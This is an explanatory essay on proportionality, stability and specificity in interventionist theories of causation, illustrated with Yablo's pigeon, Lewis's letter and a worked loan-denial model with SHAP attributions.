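# Stability, specificity and proportionality: choosing the right causal variables for an explanation

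## Causes as variables, and the choice between descriptions of one cause

Philosophers use proportionality, stability and specificity to choose between true descriptions of a cause. When someone asks why a particular thing happened, many answers are correct, and several of them describe the same feature of the world in more or less detail. For example, a car left the road because it was doing 50 mph, and also because it was doing more than 30. A proportional description includes all the detail the outcome depends on and no more. A stable causal relationship still holds when the surrounding circumstances change. A specific cause gives fine control over its effect or, in another sense of the word, has only one effect.

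The same choice comes up when a machine-learning model makes a decision about a person. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explanation might cite the applicant's exact income, income bracket, or debt-to-income ratio. All three can be true of the same refusal, so whoever explains it has to choose one.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed proportionality in 1992. Defenders of interventionism, a theory of causation, later adapted it to their theory and discussed it alongside stability and specificity. The three criteria are easiest to state in interventionist terms.

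### Variables and interventions

Interventionism starts from the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way will change E. Experimenters and statisticians have long found this idea natural. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward developed it into the version that most writers on the three criteria assume.

In this theory, causes and effects are variables. A variable is anything that can take at least two values, such as the state of a road (wet or dry) or an applicant's income. Franklin-Hall (2014) stresses in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that this requirement is very weak. Other theories require causes to be events or to meet some standard of naturalness, but here a mood, an interest rate or even a contrived either-or condition qualifies.

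According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change the value of E or its probability distribution. One intervention that works in one set of circumstances is enough, so tickling causes laughter even though it fails on people who are furious or in a coma.

Everything then hangs on what counts as an intervention. Air pressure drives both the reading on a barometer and the coming of storms, so a low reading goes with a storm. Someone who moves the needle by hand does not change the weather. But moving it by hand is no guarantee of a clean test: an experimenter who looks at the air pressure first, and sets the needle to match, will find needle and storm as closely correlated as before. Drug trials go wrong in another way. The act of handing out a pill can help patients through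 their expectations even if the drug does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the conditions that rule such cases out. An intervention on X with respect to Y must

- take full control of X, cutting it off from its usual causes;
- have no effect on Y by a route that bypasses X (the pill case);
- have no cause of its own that affects Y by a route bypassing X (the needle case);
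- leave Y's other causes as they were, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

A natural process with the right causal history can count as an intervention, even if no human is involved. The definition uses causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to something simpler, as interventionists accept. But one can check the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, which is what makes experiments informative.

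### Explaining a single event

To explain an event, on this account, is mainly to cite something that caused it. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, sets out the least that such an explanation must contain. Let the event be that a variable Y took the value y. A minimally adequate explanation of it has two parts:

1. a true statement that some variable X, distinct from Y, actually had the value x;
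2. a causal claim Y = f(X), about the values Y would take under interventions on X, which correctly implies that for at least one other value x′, setting X to x′ would have given Y a value different from y.

Here x is the actual value of X, and the other values X might have had are its contrast values. The causal claim may be inaccurate for some values of X. Blanchard follows Woodward in treating accuracy across the whole range of values as a further virtue, not a minimum requirement.

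Franklin-Hall gives the example of Andrew, who is one of the roughly one in four people who sneeze when direct sunlight hits them. The explanation of why he has just sneezed consists of the fact that he was in direct sunlight and the claim that, for him, sunlight makes the difference between sneezing and not sneezing.

In ordinary speech, people usually leave out the contrast values. "Why did he sneeze?" means why he sneezed rather than not, and "because of the sun" means the sun rather than the shade. The omission is harmless here, but it matters when the cause has many values. Two people who both say "because of her income" may have different alternative incomes in mind, and whether the claim is true depends on which alternative is meant.

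On Woodward's theory, an explanation must answer "what if things had been different" questions. This requirement rules out irrelevant facts. A man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them either. In its early form, the theory also used these questions to grade explanations. Galileo's law for falling bodies gives a stone's speed after a given time. Newton's law of gravitation also lets us work out how the fall would differ if the earth had another mass or the stone started far above the surface, so the explanation that uses it is deeper. Covering more systems does not by itself make an explanation deeper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases produces a law that covers more systems but gives no more information than Boyle's law about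 what the pressure of a gas depends on.

### Ana's loan

Suppose a model denies a loan application if the applicant's ratio of monthly debt payments to monthly income exceeds 0.40, or if the applicant has missed three or more payments. It approves all others. Ana earns 2,400 a month, pays 1,200 a month on her debts, and has missed one payment. Her ratio is 0.50, so the model denies her application.

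Few real models are this transparent, but the simplicity lets anyone check by arithmetic what the model would have done. Here are four explanations of the denial. In each, everything the explanation does not mention stays the same.

| Because… | Contrast value | Decision at the contrast value |
|---|---|---|
| her income was 2,400 | 3,200 | approval (ratio 0.375) |
| her ratio was 0.50 | 0.35 | approval |
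| her ratio was above 0.40 | 0.40 or below | approval |
| her ratio was above 0.40 or she had three missed payments | neither | approval |

Every row meets Blanchard's two conditions. Ana's one missed payment does not explain her denial, because her ratio is enough by itself. The model would still deny her if she had missed no payments, or seven. Missed payments do cause denials for other applicants, such as one with a ratio of 0.30, who is denied at the third missed payment. So a variable can affect the model's decisions without explaining Ana's denial.

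The four rows are a small sample of the possible explanations. Any income of 3,000 or more brings her ratio down to 0.40 or less, so "2,400 rather than 3,000" explains the denial, and so does "2,400 rather than" any higher figure. ("2,400 rather than 2,800" does not, since the ratio would still be about 0.43.) Her debt payments give another endless series, starting at "1,200 rather than 960". Sorting her income into brackets, or adding either-or conditions to any of these explanations, gives still more. Franklin-Hall writes that any event has "an exceedingly large number" of minimally adequate explanations, and here the number is infinite.

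The minimal conditions do not rank the four descriptions. Depth, as the early theory understood it, does rank them, but it always favors more detail, because an explanation that represents more of what the outcome depends on answers more questions about how things could have gone differently. By that standard, "her ratio was above 0.40" can never be better than a finer-grained rival, yet many people would say it is the best of the four. If they are right, something besides the number of questions answered must explain why, and Woodward and others have looked mainly to proportionality for that explanation.

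### Two causes, or one cause described twice

Explanations of the same event can differ because they cite different causes or because they describe one cause differently. Franklin-Hall uses a car crash to distinguish these cases. The road was wet and the driver was angry, and we stipulate that either a dry road or a calm driver would have prevented the crash. The state of the road and the driver's mood are distinct variables, meaning that any value of one is logically compatible with any value of the other. The wet road and the anger are two causes, so an accident investigator who reports only one has left out a cause.

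Two explanations might both cite the car's speed. One is that it took the bend at 50 mph, when 20 mph would have been safe. The other is that it was going faster than 30 mph, when 30 or less would have been safe. A car can't go 50 mph without exceeding 30, so its exact speed and whether it exceeded 30 mph are not distinct variables. Both describe the car's speed, but the first divides the possible speeds more finely. Going from the first to the second is a coarsening, which replaces a variable with one that has fewer values, each covering several of the old ones. An investigator who reports "above 30" instead of "50" leaves out no cause. Proportionality, stability and specificity are supposed to determine whether that report is better or worse.

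Describing the mechanism between a cause and its effect is different from choosing between descriptions of the cause. One can explain why a car speeds up by citing the pressed pedal or by going through the engine part by part, and one could likewise follow Ana's numbers through the division and the comparison inside the model. Franklin-Hall sets such pairs of explanations aside. Interventionists have no ground for preferring the less detailed explanation in these cases, because the part-by-part account supports every answer that the pedal explanation does, and more.

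In the loan case, Ana's income and her debt payments are distinct, like the road and the driver's temper. "Ratio 0.50" and "ratio above 0.40" describe the same thing at two levels of detail, like the speeds. Income and ratio are harder to classify. As a pair they pass the test for distinctness, since an income of 2,400 can go with any ratio, depending on the payments. Yet the ratio depends on income by definition. The problem appears only when all three variables are considered together. Let income be 2,400 or 3,200, payments 1,200 or 900, and the ratio 0.50 or 0.375. Any two of these variables can take their values in any combination, but only three of the eight combinations of all three are arithmetically possible. Because the ratio combines income and payments, citing it instead of income partly introduces a second cause and partly redescribes the first. Franklin-Hall defines distinctness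 for pairs, and allows that many explanations in science differ both in which causes they cite and in how they describe them.

Nobody can change Ana's income while holding both her payments and her ratio fixed, so it makes no sense to list the three as separate causes and ask what each does by itself. Dong observes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the usual definitions of a causal effect stop applying when the variables are logically related.

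A merged variable can also be unfit as a cause because the same value can have different effects, depending on its components. Dong's example is total cholesterol, whose two main components are HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. A medium total can come from medium amounts of both or from little HDL and a lot of LDL, and these affect the heart differently, so a medium total has no single effect. Ana's ratio is not ambiguous in this way for the model's decision, because the model approves her whether she reaches 0.375 by earning 800 more or by paying 300 less. But the ratio is ambiguous for whether she can afford her rent, because the extra income leaves her 2,000 a month after debt payments and the smaller payments leave her 1,500. Dong's general point is that a variable is fit or unfit as a cause relative to a particular effect.

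Dong also doubts that anyone will find a rigorous recipe for choosing variables. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* goes further, arguing that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. If that is right, scientists can at best use a criterion such as proportionality to choose among the variables they are already able to use.

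### Changing the input and changing the world

A machine-learning model receives a row of values for each case, one for each input variable, or feature. Ana's raw features, the ones the model receives directly, are her income, debt payments and missed payments.

"If her income had been 3,200" can mean two things. One is that someone with access to the model types 3,200 into the income field and runs it again, which produces an approval. This is a very clean intervention, because only the edit sets the field, the rest of the row stays the same, and the output can change only through that field.

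Suppose instead that Ana actually raises her income to 3,200 by taking a second job that pays 800 a month. She needs a car to get to it, and the car loan costs her 300 a month. Her payments are now 1,500, her ratio is about 0.47, and the model denies her again. Taking the job is not an intervention on her income with respect to the decision, because it also affects the decision through her debts, but she would still be denied if she took it.

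The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability draws a related distinction between setting a variable to a value, without asking how, and interventions that must be possible in some meaningful sense. In its example, we can compute what the tides would do if the moon's pull were weaker, though any physical process that weakened it might well disturb the tides in other ways. This distinction hardly matters for a model's inputs, which anyone with access can set, but it matters a great deal for Ana's real income. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes explanations by features as a foundation for "algorithmic recourse", in which a rejected applicant learns the reasons for a decision in order to contest or reverse it. A true statement about the input may be all Ana needs to contest the decision, but it can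 mislead her if she wants to reverse it, since that usually takes a change in the world.

Explanations by features often come as a feature attribution, a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to one output of the model. SHAP, a very widely used method, computes these numbers as Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they serve to divide a group's winnings among the players. The features are now the players. Imagine revealing Ana's features one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the expected output moves when a given feature arrives. The Shapley value of that feature is the average of those movements over all possible orders:

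$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

N is the set of all features, i is the feature in question, and S ranges over every group of features that excludes i. f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the bracket on the right is the change in expected output from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features there are six orders, and the weight is one third when i comes first, one sixth for each case where just one particular feature precedes it, and one third when i comes last.

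The values of all the features add up to the model's output minus a baseline, which is the output one would expect without knowing any of the features. A feature's value is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. By convention, people treat the absolute value as the feature's importance.

Hwang and colleagues' claim that this procedure simulates interventions needs a qualification, because they define f(S) as the expected output conditional on the features in S. Conditioning on a feature means observing its value, as one observes a barometer, not setting it. If people with low incomes tend to miss more payments, learning that Ana's income is low changes how many missed payments one expects her to have, so some of the effect of missed payments can be attributed to income. A version of f(S) that sets the known features and leaves the others undisturbed avoids this, but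 it gives the model some combinations of values that no applicant has.

Under either version, someone has to choose N before the calculation starts. N could contain Ana's income and her payments as two players, her ratio as one, or an income bracket in place of the exact figure, and the formula provides no basis for choosing among them.

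## Proportionality: no more and no less detail than the outcome depends on

Stephen Yablo's best-known example of proportionality is Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. Yablo preferred to say that she pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" suggests that the exact shade mattered, but she would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Because the target had some colour or other" is too general, since she would have ignored a green one.

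Lawyers and military ethicists use "proportionality" to mean a limit on how harsh a sentence or how forceful a response may be. Lee (2024), in *Proportionalities*, discusses this limit in criminal punishment, self-defence and war. Yablo's proportionality concerns only how much detail belongs in the description of a cause.

### Yablo's definition

In 1997 Yablo defined proportionality through the notion of one property "screening off" another, and *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* works the definition through for the pigeon. Being red screens off being scarlet if Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red without being scarlet. She would have, so it does. Two conditions build on this:

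- A cause is *enough* for its effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself. Red is enough, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet, or red without being crimson, and so on for every shade.
- A cause is *required* for its effect if no more general version of itself screens it off. Red is required. "Brightly coloured" is more general, but a bright target that wasn't red might have been green, and then she wouldn't have pecked.

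A proportional cause is both enough and required. Scarlet is not required, because red screens it off. "Brightly coloured" is not enough.

The definition sometimes favours the more detailed description. Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* adapts an example of Donald Davidson's, in which a bolt snaps suddenly and a bridge collapses. To decide whether the suddenness belongs in the explanation, we have to know how the bridge works. It belongs if the bridge could have shifted its load safely had the bolt given way gradually, but not if a gradual break would also have brought the bridge down.

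Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with "because it was scarlet". Some, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, think that a cause must be proportional to its effect, which makes the claim false. People often attribute this rule to Yablo, but according to the survey, that is a mistake. He judged the scarlet claim false in Sophie's case, but he wrote only that the more proportional of two candidates is "normally" preferable. Thomas Bontly thinks the claim can be true but misleading, because a speaker who bothers to say "scarlet" suggests that the shade mattered. Woodward thinks that scarlet did cause the pecking but that citing it explains less than citing red.

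Woodward is right that the claim is true by interventionism's minimal conditions, since painting the target blue would have stopped Sophie from pecking. The strict view also has a serious drawback, because it makes a great many ordinary explanations false, including "the car left the road because it was doing 50".

### Four ways to describe one colour

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, restated the idea for variables. Changes in the cause should "line up" in the right way with changes in the effect. The principle in the published version of 2010, which he labels (P), describes an ideal that an explanation can approach more or less closely:

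- (a) the explanation conveys accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different;
- (b) it conveys only such information, so that the cause has no alternative states that "fail to be associated with changes in the effect".

To apply (P), we have to know which alternatives to scarlet the speaker has in mind, and the word "scarlet" alone doesn't specify them. The table lists three possible sets of alternatives, followed by "red or not red". The middle column applies the same four patterns to Ana's debt ratio, with her one missed payment held fixed.

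| Values of the cause variable | Counterpart for Ana's ratio | Clause it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet, not scarlet | 0.50, not 0.50 | (a) |
| scarlet, cyan | 0.50, 0.35 | neither |
| a separate value for every shade | a separate value for every ratio | (b) |
| red, not red | above 0.40, not above 0.40 | neither |

Woodward takes "scarlet or not scarlet" to be the default reading of the sentence. As Blanchard explains, this reading implies that any other colour, including crimson, would have left Sophie still. That is false, so the reading breaks clause (a). Likewise, "0.50 or not 0.50" falsely implies that the model would have approved Ana at 0.45.

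A variable with a separate value for every shade correctly predicts the pecking if every red shade is paired with "pecks" and every other shade with "doesn't peck". But changing the shade from scarlet to crimson changes the value of the cause without changing the pecking, and clause (b) rules out distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

Franklin-Hall devised the "scarlet or cyan" example to show that (P) isn't sufficient. Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so everything the explanation implies is true, and each of the two values goes with a different outcome. But someone who knew only this wouldn't know what she does with crimson or green. Similarly, an applicant who learns only that 0.50 failed and 0.35 would have passed doesn't know whether 0.45 or 0.38 would have passed. Franklin-Hall therefore considers also requiring exhaustivity, which means that the cause variable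 must cover all the possibilities, but she argues that this leads to descriptions that are much too broad.

"Red or not red" satisfies both clauses and leaves out no colour.

### The objection to one-to-one matching

Clause (b) has an awkward consequence when different values of a cause produce the same effect. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober's *Against proportionality* (2012) attacks the thesis that a causal statement should include no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. In their example, a numerical variable X causes another, Y, and X = 3 and X = 22 both make Y = 6. If X is actually 3, then "X = 3" is more specific than necessary for Y = 6, because X = 22 would also have produced it.

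Suppose that X is the amount of water a field receives and Y is its yield in tonnes. The field yields 6 tonnes at 3 units of water, when the crop is parched, and at 22 units, when it is waterlogged. It yields more at amounts in between. This year the field received 3 units. "It yielded 6 tonnes because it got 3 units of water" seems like a good explanation, and it would be strange to call it false, as the strict view implies. Clause (b) has no bearing on truth, but it ranks this explanation below "because it got either 3 units or 22", since a change from 3 to 22 would leave the yield the same. That ranking is hard to accept, because a farmer who hears "3 or 22" can't tell whether to add water or drain it away.

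Cases like this are common, because any function with more possible inputs than outputs must map some inputs to the same output. A model that sorts thousands of different applications into "approve" and "deny" is one example.

Woodward accepted the objection and dropped clause (b). In his essay *Proportionality* (2021), he describes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. The first is *falsity*, where the claim implies a dependence that doesn't exist. "She pecked because the target had some colour or other" is false in this way, because Sophie doesn't peck at every coloured target. The second is *omission*, where the claim leaves out a dependence that exists and that it should represent. The ordinary interventionist conditions already rule out falsity, so Woodward regards omission as the distinctive concern of proportionality. Omission also comes in degrees, which gives him another reason not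 to treat proportionality as a condition of truth.

The revised principle, (P\*), applies to explanations of the same effect that use different cause variables. Other things being equal, we should prefer the one that represents more fully what the effect depends on. The complete curve relating water to yield now satisfies the principle, even though two different amounts of water give 6 tonnes. "Red or not red" is preferable to "scarlet or cyan", which omits what happens with all the other colours.

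But (P\*) now ranks "red" and "every shade" equally, because neither explanation contains a falsehood or an omission. Someone who has the full list of shades, with Sophie's response to each, knows exactly as much about when she pecks as someone who knows that she pecks at red. Rubenstein's companion survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, notes that in Woodward's later view, proportionality permits the coarse variable without requiring it. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced that the case of 3 and 22 should make us give up the preference for "red", though he doesn't argue the point. He could point out that the reds are next to each other in the range of colours, whereas 3 and 22 have only their yield in common.

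Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, defends the detailed description more directly. In his example, a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off a hook that can hold 20. We can explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed 32 pounds and that any picture over 20 pounds falls. Giving the exact weight does no harm, because the second part makes clear that only the 20-pound limit matters. Hitchcock thinks philosophers who insist on "more than 20 pounds" assume that a single phrase must both report what happened and convey how the effect depends on the cause. Once we state these two things separately, the objection to "32 pounds" disappears.

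He also has a reason to prefer the exact weight, because it helps determine the shipping cost, whether he can lift the picture, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it, whereas "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for the one hook. Woodward, in a reply to Hitchcock, agrees that a model with several effects may need a finer-grained cause than any one of those effects would need alone. If Ana's bank also used the debt ratio to set interest rates, "above 0.40" would still be fine enough to explain the denials but too coarse to explain the rates.

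### When finer detail stops mattering

Since a finer description can be as good as a coarse one, someone might insist on always giving the finer one to be safe. Woodward's answer is that we can often drop the finer detail without losing anything, and he calls the relation that allows this *conditional irrelevance*. Take an outcome E, a coarse variable X and a finer variable Y. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if

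1. some interventions on X would change E;
2. some interventions on Y would change E;
3. once an intervention has fixed the value of X, no further change in Y that is compatible with that value would change E.

In the loan model, for example, the ratio is the coarse variable and the pair of income and debt payments is the fine one. All the applicants below have missed one payment.

| Income | Debt payments | Ratio | Decision |
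|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,200 | 0.50 | denial |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.50 | denial |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.50 | denial |
| 3,200 | 1,200 | 0.375 | approval |
| 2,400 | 900 | 0.375 | approval |
| 8,000 | 3,000 | 0.375 | approval |

For Ana, the applicant at the top, raising only her income to 3,200 changes the decision, and so does cutting only her payments to 900, so both variables matter. But they matter only through the ratio of payments to income. At a ratio of 0.50, the model denies the application whether the income is 2,400 or 5,000, and at 0.375 it approves whatever the income. We can therefore merge the two variables into the ratio without losing anything that affects the decision. We can also coarsen the ratio, because once we know whether it is above 0.40, its exact value makes no difference.

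The third condition is demanding because it covers every compatible change in the finer variable. Suppose someone explains Ana's denial by an income bracket of 2,000 to 3,999. With her payments at 1,200, the model denies her at an income of 2,400 and approves her at 3,200, both within the bracket. Her exact income still matters once the bracket is fixed, so the bracket leaves out detail the decision depends on.

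Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on which outcome we want to explain. Ana's income and debt still matter to whether she can pay her rent, even when we know her debt-to-income ratio.

Woodward mainly wants to explain how sciences such as economics and psychology can explain anything without going down to physics. In one of his examples, the pressure of a dilute gas depends almost entirely on a few other large-scale quantities, such as its temperature and volume. Given those, the positions and speeds of the individual molecules hardly matter. He also cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. Nobody could carry out the calculation from the quarks, but on Woodward's account this inability isn't enough to justify the coarser model. The small-scale differences must also be irrelevant once the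 large-scale quantities are fixed. Where they aren't, there may be no good coarse explanation.

Finer details are probably seldom perfectly irrelevant, and Woodward allows for rare or very small exceptions to their irrelevance. *Autonomy generalised* extends his account to cases in which only some of the finer details matter. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, describe him as advising against "lossy compression", meaning coarse descriptions that discard information about the effect.

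Researchers in machine learning arrived at much the same idea when they tried to construct causal variables automatically. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues wanted to find out, for example, what it is in a grid of pixels that makes a self-driving car stop. Their method, causal feature learning, puts two states x₁ and x₂ of the input into the same group exactly when setting either one would have the same effect on the outcome Y:

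$$x_1 \sim x_2 \iff p(Y=y \mid do(x_1)) = p(Y=y \mid do(x_2)) \text{ for every } y$$

Here do(x) means an intervention that sets the input to x, and p is the probability of the outcome, so the rule also covers effects that involve chance. In Sophie's case the inputs are hues, numbered from 0 to 360 degrees around the colour wheel. She pecks with probability 1 at every red hue and probability 0 at all others, so the method yields two groups, red and not red.

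*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects this method to Yablo's definition. A group has a *determinate* effect if the outcome has the same probability whichever member of the group an intervention brings about. "Not scarlet" has no determinate effect, because Sophie would peck at a crimson target and ignore a blue one. The method is to choose the coarsest grouping in which every group has a determinate effect, much as Yablo's definition picks out the most general property that is still enough for the effect.

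The groups we get depend on the range of inputs. If we group only Ana's possible ratios, we get "above 0.40" and "not above 0.40". If we group whole applications, including missed payments, we get "ratio above 0.40 or at least three missed payments" and "neither". This second grouping raises Franklin-Hall's worry about breadth again.

### Mental causes

Yablo's 1992 paper was about how mental states can cause behavior. If a pattern of neural activity is sufficient to move a monkey's arm, the monkey's intention to reach for something seems to contribute nothing. Yablo compares the neural pattern to scarlet and the intention to red. The monkey would still have reached if it had had the same intention with a slightly different pattern of firing. The intention therefore screens off the particular pattern and is the more proportional cause.

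How much this proves depends on the version of proportionality. To conclude that the neural pattern did not cause the movement, we need a version on which disproportionate causal claims are false. Even then, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that an opponent can restate the problem without the word "cause" by saying that the neural pattern was sufficient for the movement, which alone may seem to make the intention irrelevant. Woodward's later principle supports a more modest conclusion. If the details of the firing make no difference once the intention is fixed, we may explain the movement by the intention without leaving out anything relevant, but the full neural explanation, if someone could produce it, would also be correct.

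### Information for control

Interventionists want proportionate causes because they want explanations that are useful for changing things. When an effect is determinate, a claim about the coarse cause implies the claims about its finer versions, but not the reverse. If red targets make Sophie peck, then scarlet ones do, but we can't infer from her pecking at scarlet targets whether she will peck at crimson ones. A trainer who knows that red is what matters can use any red paint to make her peck, and knows that changing scarlet to crimson won't stop her.

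Suppose the bank tells Ana only that her ratio was 0.50 and that 0.35 would have been low enough. If her income stays the same, she has to cut her monthly debt payments from 1,200 to 840 to reach 0.35. The bank left out the limit, 0.40, which she could have met by cutting them to 960.

On the other hand, "your ratio was above 0.40" doesn't tell her how far above the limit she is. The best explanation for her has Hitchcock's two-part form, giving both her actual ratio of 0.50 and the rule that the model denies anyone whose ratio is above 0.40. The coarse distinction is still essential to this explanation because it is part of the rule.

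As long as Ana's debt payments stay at 1,200, "because her income was below 3,000" is as proportionate an explanation as "because her ratio was above 0.40". But if her payments fall to 900, the income threshold drops to 2,250, while the ratio limit stays at 0.40. The model then approves her at her current income of 2,400.

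## Stability: whether the dependence survives a change of circumstances

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. Background conditions are the circumstances that neither the cause variable nor the effect variable describes. For the claim that Ana's income led to her denial, they include her debt payments, her missed payments and the weather on the day she applied. The income explanation is less stable than the ratio explanation because whether a given rise in income would get Ana approved depends on her debt payments, which the income explanation leaves out.

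*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) develops this idea from a suggestion by the philosopher David Lewis, using "sensitive" where later writers usually say "unstable". Suppose that Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered if she had thrown a minute later or in a different wind, or if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right. Now suppose that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The scratch passes the interventionist test for a cause, since the bottle would not have shattered without it. But the dependence disappears if Billy makes no promise or stays at home, and anyone told only that the bottle broke because Suzy scratched her nose will be baffled.

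How detailed a causal description is affects its stability. A slight change in the surroundings is enough to make the claim that a throw with exactly this momentum caused exactly this pattern of broken glass fail, while "a throw that hits the bottle shatters it" holds in far more circumstances.

### Sensitive causation

Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it takes another job, displacing someone else, and so on. These people marry different partners and have children who would not have existed without the letter. The children eventually die. Their deaths depend on the letter, so on Lewis's theory the letter caused them. Lewis accepted this, but he pointed out that countless small differences would have broken the chain. By contrast, if he had shot someone at point-blank range, only very unusual circumstances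 could have saved the victim.

Woodward reports that every audience laughed when he told them that the letter caused the deaths. To find what is odd about this claim, he separates two conditionals about a descendant, N: if Lewis writes the letter, N dies; if Lewis doesn't write it, N doesn't die. The first would fail if N's great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier and never met N's great-grandmother. The second is very stable, because N would hardly ever exist without the letter. Woodward concludes that our reaction depends mainly on the first conditional, which links the actual cause to the actual effect.

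He supports this with an example about a meteor. "I wrote this essay because no large meteor hit me" sounds wrong, since he might easily not have written it even if no meteor had hit him. But if a meteor kills him before he writes it, "The meteor stopped him from writing the essay" sounds normal. The same two conditionals hold in both cases, but in the second, the stable one (if a meteor hits him, he doesn't write the essay) connects the events that actually happened.

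Christopher Hitchcock suggested another reason for the laughter. When we ask what caused a death, we usually compare it with the person's survival, not with the person's never having existed. Woodward replies that "the letter caused N's birth" also sounds odd, though Hitchcock's explanation doesn't apply to it. He leaves open whether such claims are false or merely misleading. His thesis is about how people judge causes, and psychologists have since tested it in experiments.

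The letter's sensitivity as a cause doesn't come from the length of the chain. We can describe a shooting in more steps, from the damaged heart to the brain's loss of oxygen, without making the death any less certain. A cause can also work by removing an obstacle without being sensitive. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present, because lactose disables a protein that otherwise blocks the relevant genes. Biologists readily say that lactose controls the enzymes. In another example, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. Many people hesitate to say that Billy caused the bombing, though he too removed an obstacle. Woodward's explanation is that Suzy could easily have changed her mind, whereas the lactose mechanism works in most of the environments the bacterium is likely to meet.

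### Stability is not invariance

Stability concerns changes in the background. Changes in the cause itself are a separate matter, for which Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, uses the word "invariance". A relationship is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. (Some writers, Woodward sometimes among them, use "invariance" for stability as well.)

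The barometer example shows why interventionists need both invariance and stability. A low reading goes with a storm whatever the day of the week or the price of tea, so the correlation is stable under many changes. But it isn't causal, because it breaks down when someone moves the needle by hand. Stability counts in favour of a relationship as an explanation only if the relationship is invariant.

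Conversely, a relationship can hold for every value of the cause and still be unstable. For applicants with fewer than three missed payments, the rule "denied above 0.40, approved otherwise" stays correct however we change the ratio. At three missed payments the rule fails, because the model denies everyone.

A stable relationship may have exceptions. The second law of thermodynamics has them, yet it holds for almost every arrangement of the molecules in an ordinary quantity of gas. Mendel's rule that each member of a pair of genes goes to half of an organism's sex cells has exceptions too, but biologists still use it to explain how gene frequencies change. A generalization may also have no exceptions only because the circumstances that would break it have never arisen.

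### Five amounts of debt

Two of the claims we could make about Ana are that the model denied her because her income was 2,400 rather than 3,600, and that it denied her because her ratio was 0.50 rather than 0.33. At her actual monthly debt payments of 1,200, both claims describe the same change. The table shows what happens at five levels of monthly debt payments, with one missed payment throughout. The figures in brackets are the ratio that results from each income and the income needed for each ratio.

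| Debt payments | Income 2,400 | Income 3,600 | Ratio 0.50 | Ratio 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | approval (0.33) | approval (0.22) | denial (1,600) | approval (2,400) |
| 1,000 | denial (0.42) | approval (0.28) | denial (2,000) | approval (3,000) |
| 1,200 | denial (0.50) | approval (0.33) | denial (2,400) | approval (3,600) |
| 1,400 | denial (0.58) | approval (0.39) | denial (2,800) | approval (4,200) |
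| 1,600 | denial (0.67) | denial (0.44) | denial (3,200) | approval (4,800) |

The difference in income changes the decision in three of the five backgrounds. At payments of 800 the model approves both incomes, and at 1,600 it denies both. The difference in ratio changes the decision in all five. Neither difference changes the decision once missed payments reach three.

The ratio claim is more stable because the ratio already includes the payments. If payments drop to 800, income has to fall to 1,600 to keep the ratio at 0.50. We could build missed payments into the cause in the same way, as an either-or condition, though critics doubt that stability gives us a good reason to stop adding such conditions.

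The income claim holds only when payments are above 960 but no higher than 1,440 and there are fewer than three missed payments. The ratio claim holds in all those backgrounds and in others. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (2018), Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo treat this as the easy case for comparison: one claim is strictly less stable than another if it holds in some but not all of the backgrounds where the other holds, and nowhere else. If each claim holds somewhere that the other fails, we need a way to weigh the backgrounds against each other, which may not exist.

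### Which circumstances count

The score of three out of five depends partly on which five amounts were chosen. With payments of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400, the income claim would score three out of three. With 400, 800, 1,600 and 2,000, it would score zero out of four.

Woodward gives more weight to changes that aren't far-fetched. Sometimes we can naturally measure how far a change departs from what happened. If a driver skids on ice at 60 mph and ends up on the shoulder, driving at 55 would have been a smaller departure than driving at 30 or 90. By the same reasoning, payments of 1,100 are closer to Ana's situation than payments of 1,600. The income claim holds if her payments change by less than 240 in either direction, so it looks fairly stable if we consider only small changes.

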